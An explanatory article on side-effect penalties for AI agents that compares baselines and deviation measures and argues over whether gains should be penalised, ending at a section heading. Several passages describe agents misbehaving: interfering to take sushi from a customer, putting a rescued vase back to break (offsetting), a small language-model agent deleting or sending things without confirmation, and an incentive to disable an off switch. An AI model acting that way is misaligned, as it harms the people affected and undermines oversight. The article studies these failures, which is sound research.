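# Side-effect penalties that charge only for changes for the worse

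## Side effects, baselines and ways of measuring change

A side-effect penalty lowers an AI agent's reward when the agent changes its surroundings in ways that its task did not call for. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour brings the most reward. Some penalties apply to every change, while others apply only to changes that count as losses on some measure. Both kinds compare the agent's situation with a reference situation and use a rule to turn the difference into a number.

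### The vase and the omelette

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot whose task is to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because the straight path is quicker and breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can add a penalty for breaking it. But the robot could also short out sockets or damage walls, and it may not be feasible to find and penalise every such disruption individually. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, and an agent that maximises it may do great damage for a tiny advantage.

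Amodei and colleagues also argued that unplanned changes are likely to be bad on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to suit themselves, so a disruption is more likely to make them worse than better. The argument still allows for particular changes that nobody would mind.

Some tasks require irreversible damage, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. On the Future of Life Institute's website, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI laboratory DeepMind, therefore defined a side effect as a disruption of the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective. Breaking the vase is a side effect under this definition because the box-carrying robot could have gone round it, but breaking eggs for an omelette is not. The aim is a penalty that discourages only unnecessary damage, without anyone having to list what the robot may break.

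The same fault turns up in agents built on language models. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, studied small models that manage calendars and mailboxes by calling software tools, and they link this subject to the older work on side effects. Such models delete things without asking and repeat actions that should happen once. Before extra training, one of them deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times on a single test set. Kovalenko and Redchych propose labelling every tool by its effect on the world, as harmless, reading, writing or destructive. That works where someone can do the labelling, but a general side-effect penalty should make such labelling unnecessary.

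### Reward with a penalty attached

Researchers usually state the problem in a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands and whether the vase is whole. At each step the agent observes the state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in every state. Discounting gives later rewards less weight. A reward k steps away has the weight γ^k, where γ lies between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away has a weight of about 0.37. The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards. One of its actions is to do nothing (the "noop"), which has the same effect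 as switching the agent off for a step.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the agent's total reward at each step as

r − β · d(current state; baseline)

Here r is the task reward and the baseline is the reference situation. The deviation measure d is a function that assigns a number to the gap between the current state and the baseline. The weight β sets how heavily deviation counts against task reward.

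Suppose that one robot loses 2 units of reward by walking round a vase, that another earns 50 for making an omelette, and that breaking either the vase or the eggs produces a deviation of 0.5. With β = 10, the penalty for breakage is 5, so the first robot walks round the vase and the second still cooks. Any β between 4 and 100 would have the same result. A hard constraint lacks this flexibility. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a rule never to make the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette, however large the reward for it. However, the penalty formula separates intended effects from side effects only by how much reward is at stake. If the short cut through the vase were worth 60, no single β could protect the vase and still allow the omelette.

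Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that if the penalty weight β is too small, the side effects remain, and if it is too large, the agent doesn't do its work. The natural procedure is to start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful, but if the step size is fixed, a single step can take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm.

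Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained a four-billion-parameter language model on command-line tasks, once with a reward for success alone and once with an added penalty for destructive commands. The penalty reduced violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Task success was similarly low in both conditions (12 and 10 per cent), so the experiment provides evidence about harm but little about skill. In a separate test with only the penalty, success dropped to zero in every run, because an agent can avoid breaking rules by doing nothing. Their penalty applies to listed actions and uses no baseline. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to the formula. It defines an action's utility as its outcome minus β times the rate of harm relative to a reference action, and uses surgery on early-stage patients as an example.

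### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. It works well when only the agent changes the world. If other people or processes also change it, the agent is penalized for their changes too, and can reduce its penalty by preventing them. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, and tested for it in a small gridworld, a board on which the agent moves one square at a time, laid out as a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after every action, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and can reach it just as fast whether or not it touches the dish. A starting-state baseline counts the eaten meal as a deviation, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt. The agent did this with both of the more refined deviation measures the team tried, and stopped when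 they changed the baseline.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later defined the incentive to interfere precisely. The definition sets the task reward to zero, so that only the penalty or bonus for side effects remains. There is an incentive to interfere if some policy then scores better than the default policy, such as doing nothing. In the restaurant example, an agent with no task would still gain by taking the dish.

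The inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start, removes that incentive. The person would eat the sushi in that case too, so the agent is no longer penalised for the meal. However, this baseline introduces a new problem called offsetting, in which the agent undoes an effect to move back towards the baseline, even if that effect was the goal of its task. For example, the agent may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

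*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. This baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action. The agent is penalized for each action only once, when it takes it. After that, the result is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by reversing it. The penalty for doing nothing is always zero.

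A comparison over a single step misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing in that step. Designers handle this with inaction rollouts. They simulate a future in which the agent stays idle, once from the state after the action and once from the state after doing nothing, and compare the two. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized when it lets go. Turner and colleagues compare the futures at one chosen later step. Krakovna and colleagues take a discounted average over all later steps, which also catches effects that arrive after any fixed horizon.

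Rollouts have a flaw too, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrated in a 2020 paper. An agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and unless it closes the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. Closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty, because by then the broken vase is the default outcome. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended measuring from the start of the episode after all. Lindner and colleagues consider the problem unsolved, because that baseline encourages the agent to close the door but also to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

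### From unreachable states to lost value

The leading deviation measures are based on what the agent can still do from a given state. Counting physical differences instead would not work, because every action rearranges an enormous number of atoms. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, retell an extreme case in which an AI system has slightly unbalanced the Earth and foresees that the planets' orbits will shift over a billion years as a result. Compared with that much displaced mass, killing all humans would register as trivial.

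The reachability of a state y from a state x expresses how easily an agent in x can get to y:

R(x; y) = the largest expected value of γ_r^N that any policy achieves

N is the number of steps the agent takes to reach a state, and γ_r is a discount factor for reachability. With γ_r = 0.99, a state ten steps away has reachability 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has reachability 0. If γ_r = 1, distance does not matter, and R is the highest probability of ever reaching the state.

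One could now charge the agent 1 − R(current; baseline), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. This measure hits its maximum of 1 after any irreversible step, so it is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred, and a cook who has cracked the first egg pays nothing more for setting fire to the kitchen. Relative reachability repairs the defect by asking how much harder all states have become to reach:

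(1 / number of states) · Σ_s max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Each broken vase makes more states unreachable, so the penalty grows with the damage. Krakovna and colleagues compared the simple measure with relative reachability in a gridworld where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, or take a slightly longer path and push it sideways. Neither push is strictly reversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The simple measure penalized both pushes equally, and its agent chose the corner under every baseline. The agent using relative reachability took the longer path.

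Turner and colleagues measure change in terms of goals instead of states. A state's attainable utility under a given reward function is the most reward an agent could collect from that state. They choose a set of auxiliary reward functions, used only to measure side effects, and penalize the agent for changing its attainable utility under each. They divide the total penalty by the attainable utility that remains after doing nothing, so that the units of the auxiliary rewards do not matter. Five random auxiliary functions were enough in these small gridworlds, which Turner and colleagues take as evidence that the ability to pursue one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to pursue others.

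Krakovna and colleagues observed that the two measures share one general form:

Σ_x w_x · f(V_x(baseline) − V_x(current))

The index x runs over sources of value, which the measure uses to score states. Relative reachability has one source per state, and V_x is the reachability of that state. Attainable utility has one source per auxiliary reward function. The weights w_x are often equal shares that sum to 1. The function f acts on the difference for a single source, V_x(baseline) − V_x(current). This difference is usually abbreviated to the letter d alone, and it is positive when there is a loss.

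Relative reachability uses f(d) = max(d, 0), a one-sided penalty that applies to losses but not gains. This is also called a truncated or decrease-only penalty. Attainable utility, as Turner and colleagues defined it, uses f(d) = |d|, a two-sided penalty that treats gains and losses of the same size equally. Either function can be used with either measure, and Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures with both functions. One-sided penalties remain in use. For example, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines the stepwise inaction baseline with a penalty for negative effects only.

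A small calculation shows how much the two choices can differ. Suppose a robot carrying boxes through a warehouse leaves some crates in front of a cupboard and unlocks a storeroom. Let ease of access to the cupboard and ease of access to the storeroom be the two sources of value, each with weight ½.

| Source of value | Baseline | Current | d | One-sided f(d) | Two-sided f(d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
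| Cupboard | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Storeroom | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Weighted sum | | | | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The one-sided penalty counts only the blocked cupboard. Because it applies f to each source before summing, the gain in storeroom access adds nothing to the sum and does not offset the loss of access to the cupboard. More than half of the two-sided charge comes from the storeroom, a change that the warehouse's owner may well welcome, or may have locked the door to prevent. If the robot now raises access to the storeroom from 0.7 to 1, the two-sided charge climbs to 0.5 and the one-sided charge stays at 0.15. That leaves open how an agent will behave when gains carry no charge, and what its designers must have assumed about better and worse.

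## Why designers made improvements free

A two-sided side-effect penalty counts a gain against the agent, while a one-sided penalty ignores it. A designer could also reward the agent for a gain by setting f(d) = d, which would give the warehouse robot a bonus of 0.2 for the easier access to the storeroom. The designers of relative reachability chose a one-sided penalty. They defended the choice with an argument about irreversible events and an example about a vase, but part of that defence failed within months.

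### Two kinds of asymmetry

An agent can break a vase in a moment and may never be able to restore it. A distance measure can reflect this by taking different values in the two directions. The simple measure 1 − R(current; baseline), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline, already does this, although its formula has no step that discards gains. It is high if the vase is broken now but whole in the baseline, and low in the opposite case.

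The one-sided version of relative reachability is asymmetric only because it replaces each difference in reachability, d, with max(d, 0), which drops the negative differences. Swapping the current situation and the baseline changes only the sign of each d. The two-sided version uses the absolute value |d|, which removes the sign, so its total is the same in both directions.

A world with two states is enough to show this. The vase is intact or broken, one step leads from intact to broken, and nothing leads back. With γ_r = 1, so that distance does not matter, the three measures give these values:

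| Measure | Agent breaks the vase (baseline: intact) | Agent saves the vase (baseline: broken) |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of return | 1 | 0 |
| Relative reachability, one-sided | 0.5 | 0 |
| Relative reachability, two-sided | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who objects to the last row could therefore adopt either of the other two measures. Arguing that breaking something should be penalized more than saving something does not by itself justify max(d, 0).

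### Causing an event and preventing it

The first version of the relative reachability paper, from June 2018, set out several properties that a side-effect penalty should have. Property 3 requires a higher penalty for irreversible effects than for reversible ones. Krakovna and colleagues used it against symmetric distances. Laid out premise by premise, the argument is:

1. Some events turn a situation x into a situation y from which nobody can return to x. The breaking of a vase is one.
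2. An agent that causes such an event is in y while the baseline is x, and cannot get back to the baseline.
3. An agent that prevents the event is in x while the baseline is y. It can still reach the baseline by letting the event happen.
4. Causing the event is therefore an irreversible effect and preventing it a reversible one, so by Property 3 causing it should cost more.
5. A symmetric measure gives the pair x and y the same number in either order.
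6. A symmetric measure therefore charges equally for causing and for preventing the event, and violates Property 3.

The third premise holds only while the event can still happen. If a robot keeps someone from boarding the last train of the night, it cannot get them onto that train an hour later, so the prevention is as final as the event would have been. Relative reachability handles this case because being on that train has become unreachable, which counts as a loss.

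Property 3 is harder to defend as a guide to harm, because it ranks effects by whether anyone can undo them, not by how bad they are. In the 2018 sushi restaurant tests, an agent with one-sided relative reachability and the inaction baseline occasionally knocked the dish off the belt by accident, leaving the customer without a meal. The penalty stayed at zero because the dish could still be eaten, so the agent had no incentive to put it back.

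The conclusion also doesn't fully justify making improvements free, because a penalty that charged half as much for gains as for losses would satisfy Property 3 too. The example of the vase on the conveyor belt comes closest to providing the missing reason.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

In this gridworld, a vase travels along a belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward (50 in the 2018 version) for taking the vase off the belt. An idle agent would have let the vase fall, so the inaction baseline soon contains a broken vase, and rescuing the vase counts as a deviation.

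Suppose, as in the two-state world, that a saved vase produces a two-sided deviation of 0.5 at every step. Suppose also that 15 steps remain after the rescue, that the baseline vase has already broken, and that a vase put back on the belt breaks after 4 steps. The agent then receives a total of 50 − 7.5β for keeping the vase, 50 − 2β for putting it back, and 0 for never touching it. Putting the vase back is better than keeping it for any positive β, so no positive β produces a lasting rescue. Once β exceeds 25, the agent does best by leaving the vase alone from the start. Penalizing gains at half the rate would only raise this threshold to 50.

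Under the one-sided penalty, the agent loses no reward for rescuing the vase. It gets 50 whether it keeps the vase or puts it back, so it has no incentive to offset the rescue. It also has no incentive to protect the vase, since a second fall would only return the vase to the baseline.

In the 2018 tests, Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern with a symmetric distance based on state variables such as the positions of objects. Below a certain β, the agent rescued the vase and put it back, which they then called overcompensation. Above that β, it did not touch the vase. With relative reachability and the inaction baseline, the agent kept the vase whole. But this comparison changed both what the penalty measured and how it treated gains.

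The 2019 revision of the paper separated them. Krakovna and colleagues used tabular Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of the long-run reward it expects from each action in each state and corrects the entries as it goes. They combined three baselines with three deviation measures, with and without discounting, and ran the relative reachability and attainable utility measures in both one-sided and two-sided form. Each combination ran with 20 random seeds. They also searched over a grid of values for β, so that a penalty would not fail merely because of a badly chosen weight. For relative reachability, the agents' behaviour towards the rescued vase was as follows:

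| Baseline | Discounted, one-sided | Discounted, two-sided | Undiscounted, one-sided | Undiscounted, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | keeps it | keeps it | keeps it | keeps it |
| Inaction | puts it back | puts it back | keeps it | puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | keeps it | keeps it | keeps it | keeps it |

Discounted attainable utility and discounted difficulty of return also led to offsetting under the inaction baseline. The choice between one-sided and two-sided penalties therefore made a difference in only one setting, undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline.

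Discounting spoils the result because it makes reachability depend on how many steps away a state is. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna explained that a broken vase is slightly easier to reach from the baseline, where it is already broken, than from a state where it is still intact. In the two-state world with γ_r = 0.99, the reachability of "broken" is 1 from the baseline and 0.99 after the rescue. This loss of 0.01 produces a one-sided penalty of 0.005 per step. That is a hundredth of the two-sided penalty, but the agent has already collected its reward and has no opposing incentive. The 2018 paper already included a warning that relative reachability could lead to overcompensation with strong discounting and long episodes.

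Krakovna gave little weight to the one setting where the two kinds of penalty differed, because the stepwise baseline was the better choice anyway. With that baseline, neither kind of penalty led the agent to put the vase back.

### The car that has to steer

By then the vase argument had lost much of its force in a debate with Alexander Turner. In the 2018 forum post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner proposed preserving attainable utility. He started from the idea that a bad impact is a decrease in our ability to achieve our goals, then dropped the word "bad" and defined impact as any change in that ability, up or down. One reader asked why accidentally helping a utility function should count as much as accidentally hurting it. Krakovna worried that penalizing gains could "cripple" the agent by making it settle for worse solutions than safety required.

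In the exchange that followed, Krakovna conceded that Property 3 was not needed to prevent offsetting. The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting with either kind of penalty, because putting the rescued vase back counts as a loss once the vase is part of the baseline.

Krakovna still held that a measure should distinguish between causing and preventing an event, especially an irreversible one, and that a stepwise baseline does not do this by itself. For example, if an agent driving on a motorway does nothing for a moment, the car leaves the road and hits whoever is standing there, so every steering correction prevents a crash. A two-sided penalty depends on how much the car staying on the road differs from the crash that doing nothing would have caused. That difference is large, so the penalty discourages the agent from steering.

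Let h be the measured value that a crash would destroy, and let the reward for arriving be 50. Steering brings 50 − βh if one correction is enough, while doing nothing brings 0, because the penalty for doing nothing is always zero. With β = 10, the agent steers if h is below 5 and crashes if h is higher. If the drive takes ten such corrections, the limit falls to 0.5. The incentive to allow the crash therefore grows with the damage it would do. Krakovna made this point with the number of people at the roadside: if that number grows while the reward stays fixed, the agent eventually prefers to do nothing. A one-sided penalty does not penalize steering, so the agent steers for any positive reward.

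The number of people matters only if the sources of value include them. If the penalty measures what the agent can still achieve, the crash may appear mainly as a wrecked car. The perverse incentive remains, because a wrecked car is also a large loss of attainable utility. The later version by Turner and colleagues strengthens this incentive by dividing the penalty by the attainable utility left after doing nothing. If the crash would destroy nearly everything, the divisor is small and the penalty for avoiding the crash is correspondingly large.

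One of Turner's replies was that, in practice, a two-sided penalty differs between crashing and steering because people react differently to the two. People may switch off an agent whose behaviour displeases them, which changes what it can attain and so raises its penalty. Turner thought this effect was probably strong but was unsure how far anyone could rely on it. Turner also expected the agent's goal to point very roughly in the right direction, which would favour some impacts over others.

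Another reply was to treat the journey as one action. The agent would activate a self-driving system once and receive one penalty for the whole ride, however many crashes the system avoided. Krakovna objected that a single penalty for a long ride makes it harder for the agent to learn which part of its behaviour caused it. It also moves the comparison back to the start of the ride, so the agent is penalised for other people's reactions to the car. And a designer may not know beforehand when doing nothing will be disastrous.

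Turner accepted that the ordinary rule was too harsh for driving, but was inclined to think the problem was not general. The 2018 proposal measures impact in units of a small reference action, such as making one paperclip, and designers would gradually raise the agent's allowance until it could do its work. An additional check, intent verification, heavily penalises actions that do not serve the agent's goal, and Turner expected it to block bad behaviour here. Turner also suggested that the agent could be kept in a laboratory, where doing nothing is harmless. That avoids the steering problem by restricting where the agent works, but the objection still applies to cars, ventilators and anything else that needs constant attention.

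The example reflected a disagreement between Krakovna and Turner about what the penalty is for. Krakovna pointed out that people want advanced AI systems to eventually have a large beneficial impact, and wanted a penalty that prevents only unnecessary damage. Turner wanted systems that answer technical questions while gaining little power. Penalizing gains suits that purpose, partly because it discourages an agent from disabling its off switch. Krakovna noted that either penalty function can be swapped for the other, so designers did not have to settle the disagreement first.

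Leaving improvements unpenalised removes an obstacle to steering but doesn't give the agent a reason to steer. In the motorway case, that reason comes from the reward for arriving. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, a forum post by Krakovna under a nickname, Vika (2020) describes a drive in which that reward works against safety. The agent accelerates towards its destination, and unless it brakes, the car will run a red light and hit a pedestrian. As with the open front door, the agent is penalised for the predicted harm at the outset, and hitting the pedestrian adds no further penalty. A two-sided penalty would also penalise braking. Even under a one-sided penalty, which would not, the agent drives on because braking would delay its arrival.

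These two examples led Krakovna to give up the stepwise baseline in 2020. Offsetting was no longer always a fault, because closing the door also undoes something the agent did. But Krakovna had played down the difference between the two kinds of penalty in the vase experiment because the stepwise baseline was better, and that reason no longer applied.

### Credit only for what was possible anyway

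The 2020 paper on future tasks also avoids penalizing improvements, but for a different reason. Krakovna and colleagues argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A broken vase would not matter if nobody ever used the room again, but someone may want to put flowers in the vase next week.

The method therefore gives the agent an extra reward for remaining able to carry out future tasks. Since nobody knows those tasks yet, it treats every state as an equally likely goal. The value of a future task is the reachability of its goal, with γ as the discount factor. In the basic version, the agent receives the average of these values, multiplied by β and, before the end of the episode, by 1 − γ.

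The basic version pays for gains. Write V for the value of a task from the current state and V′ for its value from the inaction baseline. Then

V = V′ − (V′ − V) = V′ − d

The agent cannot influence V′, so it maximises −d, which a gain raises by as much as an equal loss lowers it. Krakovna and colleagues show the consequence in a world that passes irreversibly from state 0 to state 1 unless the agent intervenes. Let F(0) and F(1) be the probabilities that the future task has state 0 or state 1 as its goal. The agent gains by intervening whenever F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1). With γ = 0.99, it will intervene unless state 1 is at least a hundred times as likely as state 0 to be the goal.

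To remove this incentive, the method adds an imaginary reference agent that starts from the baseline state and pursues the same goal as the real agent. The real agent collects the reward only when both have reached the goal, so if it arrives first, it has to wait. If the reference agent can never reach the goal, for example because the task needs sushi that someone would have eaten by default, the real agent gets no reward for that task.

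Let the two journeys take n and n′ steps. The reward comes after max(n, n′) steps, so its value is γ^max(n, n′). Because γ is below 1, the longer journey has the smaller value, and the credit is therefore the smaller of V and V′. This can be rewritten as

min(V, V′) = V′ − max(V′ − V, 0)

If V is at least V′, the maximum is zero and both sides equal V′. If V is smaller, the right-hand side becomes V′ − (V′ − V), which is V. The term after the minus sign is the one-sided penalty, and averaging it over all goal states gives relative reachability. The paper's equation has the same form, with γ^n and γ^n′ in place of V and V′. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that the two methods create the same incentives in deterministic environments.

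Krakovna and colleagues' experiments also directly compare rewarding gains with leaving them free. Their reference agent caps the credit for gains. In the sushi restaurant, the agent interfered once per episode without the reference agent and never with it. Both versions went around a vase in their path and pushed the box to where they could still move it. When the researchers replaced the exact calculation with a small neural network, adding the reference agent cut interference from 0.64 to 0.05 cases per episode and left the rates of side effects unchanged. They did not test a version that penalizes gains, so their results provide no evidence on whether gains should be penalized or free.

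The equivalence depends on a deterministic environment. With randomness, the paper's formula becomes the expected value of γ^max(N, N′), where N and N′ are the uncertain lengths of the two journeys and the two agents' outcomes are independent. Suppose a goal takes one step with probability ½ and is otherwise out of reach. An agent that has changed nothing has V = V′ = 0.495, but both agents succeed only a quarter of the time, so its reward is 0.2475. If it first makes the goal certain for itself, its reward is 0.495. The agent is again rewarded for improving its own chances, which gives it a reason to interfere.

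Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a visitor who knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent should not stop the visitor from knocking it over, or break the vase itself when the visitor would have left it intact. They suggest comparing the agent with a baseline that has the same random events. A simulator can provide this baseline, but they do not know how to produce it outside a simulator.

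The agent must also be unable to influence V′, as is the case with the starting-state and inaction baselines. Under a stepwise baseline, the agent can raise V′ because its earlier actions determine where the reference agent starts. For example, taking the sushi off the belt preserves options for later comparisons. The weighting over time also differs. Relative reachability applies the full β at every step, which gives the agent another reason to finish quickly, whereas the future-tasks reward uses the smaller weight β(1 − γ) until the episode ends.

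Returning to the inaction baseline brings back offsetting on the conveyor belt, where the agent rescues the vase and then puts it back to break. Krakovna and colleagues now blame the task's reward function, which gives the agent one reward for taking the vase off the belt but none for keeping it intact. On AXRP, Krakovna recalled that in an early version of the gridworld the agent kept moving the vase off and on to collect the reward again, until a layout change made a second rescue impossible. A better design would reward the agent for every step at which the vase is intact. Where that is impractical and rewards are rare, Krakovna proposes restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a reward.

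Under the first of these repairs, it matters again whether improvements are penalized. In the two-state world with γ_r = 0.99, an agent that saves the vase is penalized 0.505β per step under a two-sided penalty and 0.005β under a one-sided one. If the task gives a reward of 1 for each step with an intact vase, the agent destroys the vase once β exceeds about 2 under the two-sided penalty, but β would have to exceed 200 under the one-sided penalty.

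Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, doubted that designers could write all the good consequences of a task into its reward. An agent that finds a cure for cancer also causes people to live longer and do things they would not otherwise have done. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and had no satisfactory answer. A two-sided penalty with an inaction baseline would keep penalizing the agent for those extra years of life, while a one-sided penalty would not if the measure scores them as a gain.

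## The ranking of states contained in the formula

A one-sided penalty must score some changes as gains and others as losses, so it always contains a ranking of states, even if its designer never wrote one down. A little algebra is enough to extract the ranking and find where the designer's choices affect it.

### States that cost nothing

Suppose that every weight w_x is positive. The one-sided penalty is then a sum of nonnegative terms, so it is zero only if every term is zero. The term for a source of value x is zero when V_x(current) is at least V_x(baseline). The penalty is therefore zero exactly when the current state scores at least as high as the baseline on every source. Krakovna and colleagues note the special case of relative reachability, where the penalty is zero when every state is at least as reachable from the current state as from the baseline.

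The notation a ≽ b means that state a scores at least as high as state b on every source. This relation is reflexive, because every state scores at least as high as itself. It is also transitive, because if a ≽ b and b ≽ c, then V_x(a) ≥ V_x(b) ≥ V_x(c) for each source, so a ≽ c. A relation with these two properties is called a preorder. Unlike the ordering of ordinary numbers, this one allows different states to tie, and it leaves two states incomparable when each scores higher than the other on some source.

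An example in the appendix of the relative reachability paper has all of this in four states. An agent can break either of two vases and cannot mend them. With undiscounted reachability, the one-sided penalty for each pair of states is:

| Baseline | Current: both intact | Current: only first broken | Current: only second broken | Current: both broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 0 | ½ | ½ | ¾ |
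| Only first broken | 0 | 0 | ¼ | ¼ |
| Only second broken | 0 | ¼ | 0 | ¼ |
| Both broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The state with two intact vases ranks at the top, since its penalty is zero against any baseline, and the state with two broken vases ranks at the bottom. The two states in between are incomparable. Neither can be reached from the other, so the penalty is ¼ whichever of the two is the baseline.

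A positive penalty therefore shows only that the current state does not rank at least as high as the baseline. It may rank lower, or the two may be incomparable. Suppose the first vase would have broken by itself. An agent that saves it and smashes the second receives a penalty of ¼, the same as an agent that lets the first break and smashes the second.

One-sided penalties fit the standard mathematics of distances without symmetry, often called quasimetrics. Like an ordinary distance, a one-sided penalty is zero from a state to itself, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The latter property, the triangle inequality, holds because max(p + q, 0) is never larger than max(p, 0) + max(q, 0). Müller and Wiesel (2026), in *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport*, call a function with these properties a quasi-pseudo-metric, where "pseudo" means that different points may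 lie at distance zero. They obtain a preorder from it by the same rule as above, with x ≤ y whenever the distance from x to y is zero. The triangle inequality makes this order transitive, because if the distances from x to y and from y to z are both zero, the distance from x to z must also be zero. *Weakly weighted generalised quasi-metric spaces and semilattices* (2022) calls an order derived from a distance in this way a "specialisation order". *Functional analysis in asymmetric normed spaces* (2010) gives max(d, 0) as a standard example, with max(−d, 0), the increase-only penalty, as its mirror image.

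### The ranking inside relative reachability

Conversely, any preorder can be reproduced by some list of sources. *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) credits this result to Evren and Ok and calls such a list a multi-utility representation. *Representing preorders with injective monotones* (2021) gives a simple construction with one function for each state s, which is 1 at every state that ranks at least as high as s and 0 everywhere else. On a finite set of states, a designer can therefore make a one-sided penalty encode any preorder by choosing the sources, including a preorder that ranks the broken vases highest.

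In a deterministic world, undiscounted relative reachability has exactly the form of that construction. Its source for a state s is 1 at the states from which the agent can get to s, and 0 at the others. The ranking it represents is therefore:

a ≽ b exactly when the agent can get from a to b

If the agent can get from a to b, it can then reach everything that is reachable from b, so a matches b on every source. Conversely, b is reachable from itself, so a state can match b on every source only if b is reachable from that state.

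Every state thus ranks at least as high as any state that can follow from it, which limits what can count as a gain. If the baseline is the starting state, anything the agent can still reach was also reachable at the start, because the agent got to its current state from there. No difference d can then be negative, so the one-sided and two-sided penalties are equal. Under the inaction baseline, d can be negative only if doing nothing would have closed off an option, as with the vase that would have fallen off the belt. An agent scored this way can preserve options but never create them. There can be exceptions when outcomes depend on chance. If picking a lock works half the time, the agent gains reachability when it succeeds.

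With discounting, every state except the baseline is charged, because the baseline has reachability 1 from itself and at most γ_r from anywhere else. Any two distinct states become incomparable, and the ranking remains only in the size of the charges. In the example with two vases and γ_r = 0.99, the charge is about 0.4975 if both vases are intact in the baseline and one is broken in the actual state, and about 0.005 in the reverse case. The smaller charge arises in the same way as the one that led agents to put a rescued vase back on the belt.

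### Half a penalty and half a reward

A second piece of algebra separates the size of a change from its direction. For any number d,

max(d, 0) = (|d| + d) / 2

If d is positive, the right-hand side is (d + d)/2 = d. If d is negative, |d| and d cancel and the result is zero. Now let W(s) = Σ_x w_x · V_x(s) be the weighted total score of a state. Applying the identity to every source and adding up gives

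one-sided penalty = ½ · two-sided penalty + ½ · (W(baseline) − W(current))

With this penalty, the agent's total reward is

r − (β/2) · two-sided penalty + (β/2) · (W(current) − W(baseline))

A one-sided penalty has the same effect as a two-sided penalty of half the strength plus a reward, also of half the strength, for raising every source of value. This follows because gain plus loss equals the absolute distance, and gain minus loss equals the difference between the totals. Müller and Wiesel use both facts for ordinary numbers.

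The warehouse robot that blocked a cupboard and unlocked a storeroom raised W from 0.55 to 0.60, at a two-sided penalty of 0.35. Compare this change with its exact reverse, in which a robot clears the cupboard and locks the storeroom:

| Change | Half the two-sided penalty | Half of W(baseline) − W(current) | One-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the cupboard, unlock the storeroom | 0.175 | −0.025 | 0.15 |
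| Clear the cupboard, lock the storeroom | 0.175 | +0.025 | 0.20 |

The two-sided part is the same in both rows, so the difference of 0.05 between the charges comes entirely from W. More generally, for any states a and b, the charge for going from a to b minus the charge for going from b to a is W(a) − W(b). If a ≽ b, then W(a) ≥ W(b), so W is consistent with the preorder. W also orders pairs that are incomparable under the preorder.

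The only way to divide max(d, 0) into a part that ignores the sign of d and a part that changes sign with d is |d|/2 + d/2. Other splits are possible, such as a full two-sided penalty that then subtracts the amount for gains, but they don't separate the formula in this way. Intermediate penalties can be divided the same way. A penalty half as large for gains as for losses equals ¾|d| + ¼d, so it contains the same W at half the strength. Only equal rates for gains and losses remove W completely.

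The reward for raising W does not make the agent seek improvements beyond the baseline. If the agent raises a source with weight w by 0.1 from the baseline, it gains 0.05βw from the reward and loses 0.05βw to the two-sided penalty. Below the baseline, raising the source also reduces the penalty, so restoring 0.1 is worth 0.1βw. The basic version of the future-task method rewards W without an offsetting penalty, and Krakovna and colleagues found that its agent took the sushi.

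A formula that penalizes both gains and losses can also favor one direction. Turner and colleagues divide their penalty by the total attainable utility that remains after doing nothing. An action that raises this total from 1 to 2 by improving every auxiliary value receives a penalty of 1, while one that lowers it from 2 to 1 by reducing every value receives a penalty of ½. Gains and losses of the same size receive the same penalty from any one baseline, but reversing a change also changes the baseline, and therefore the divisor, so the penalty slightly favors losses over gains.

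### Signs, weights and the list of sources

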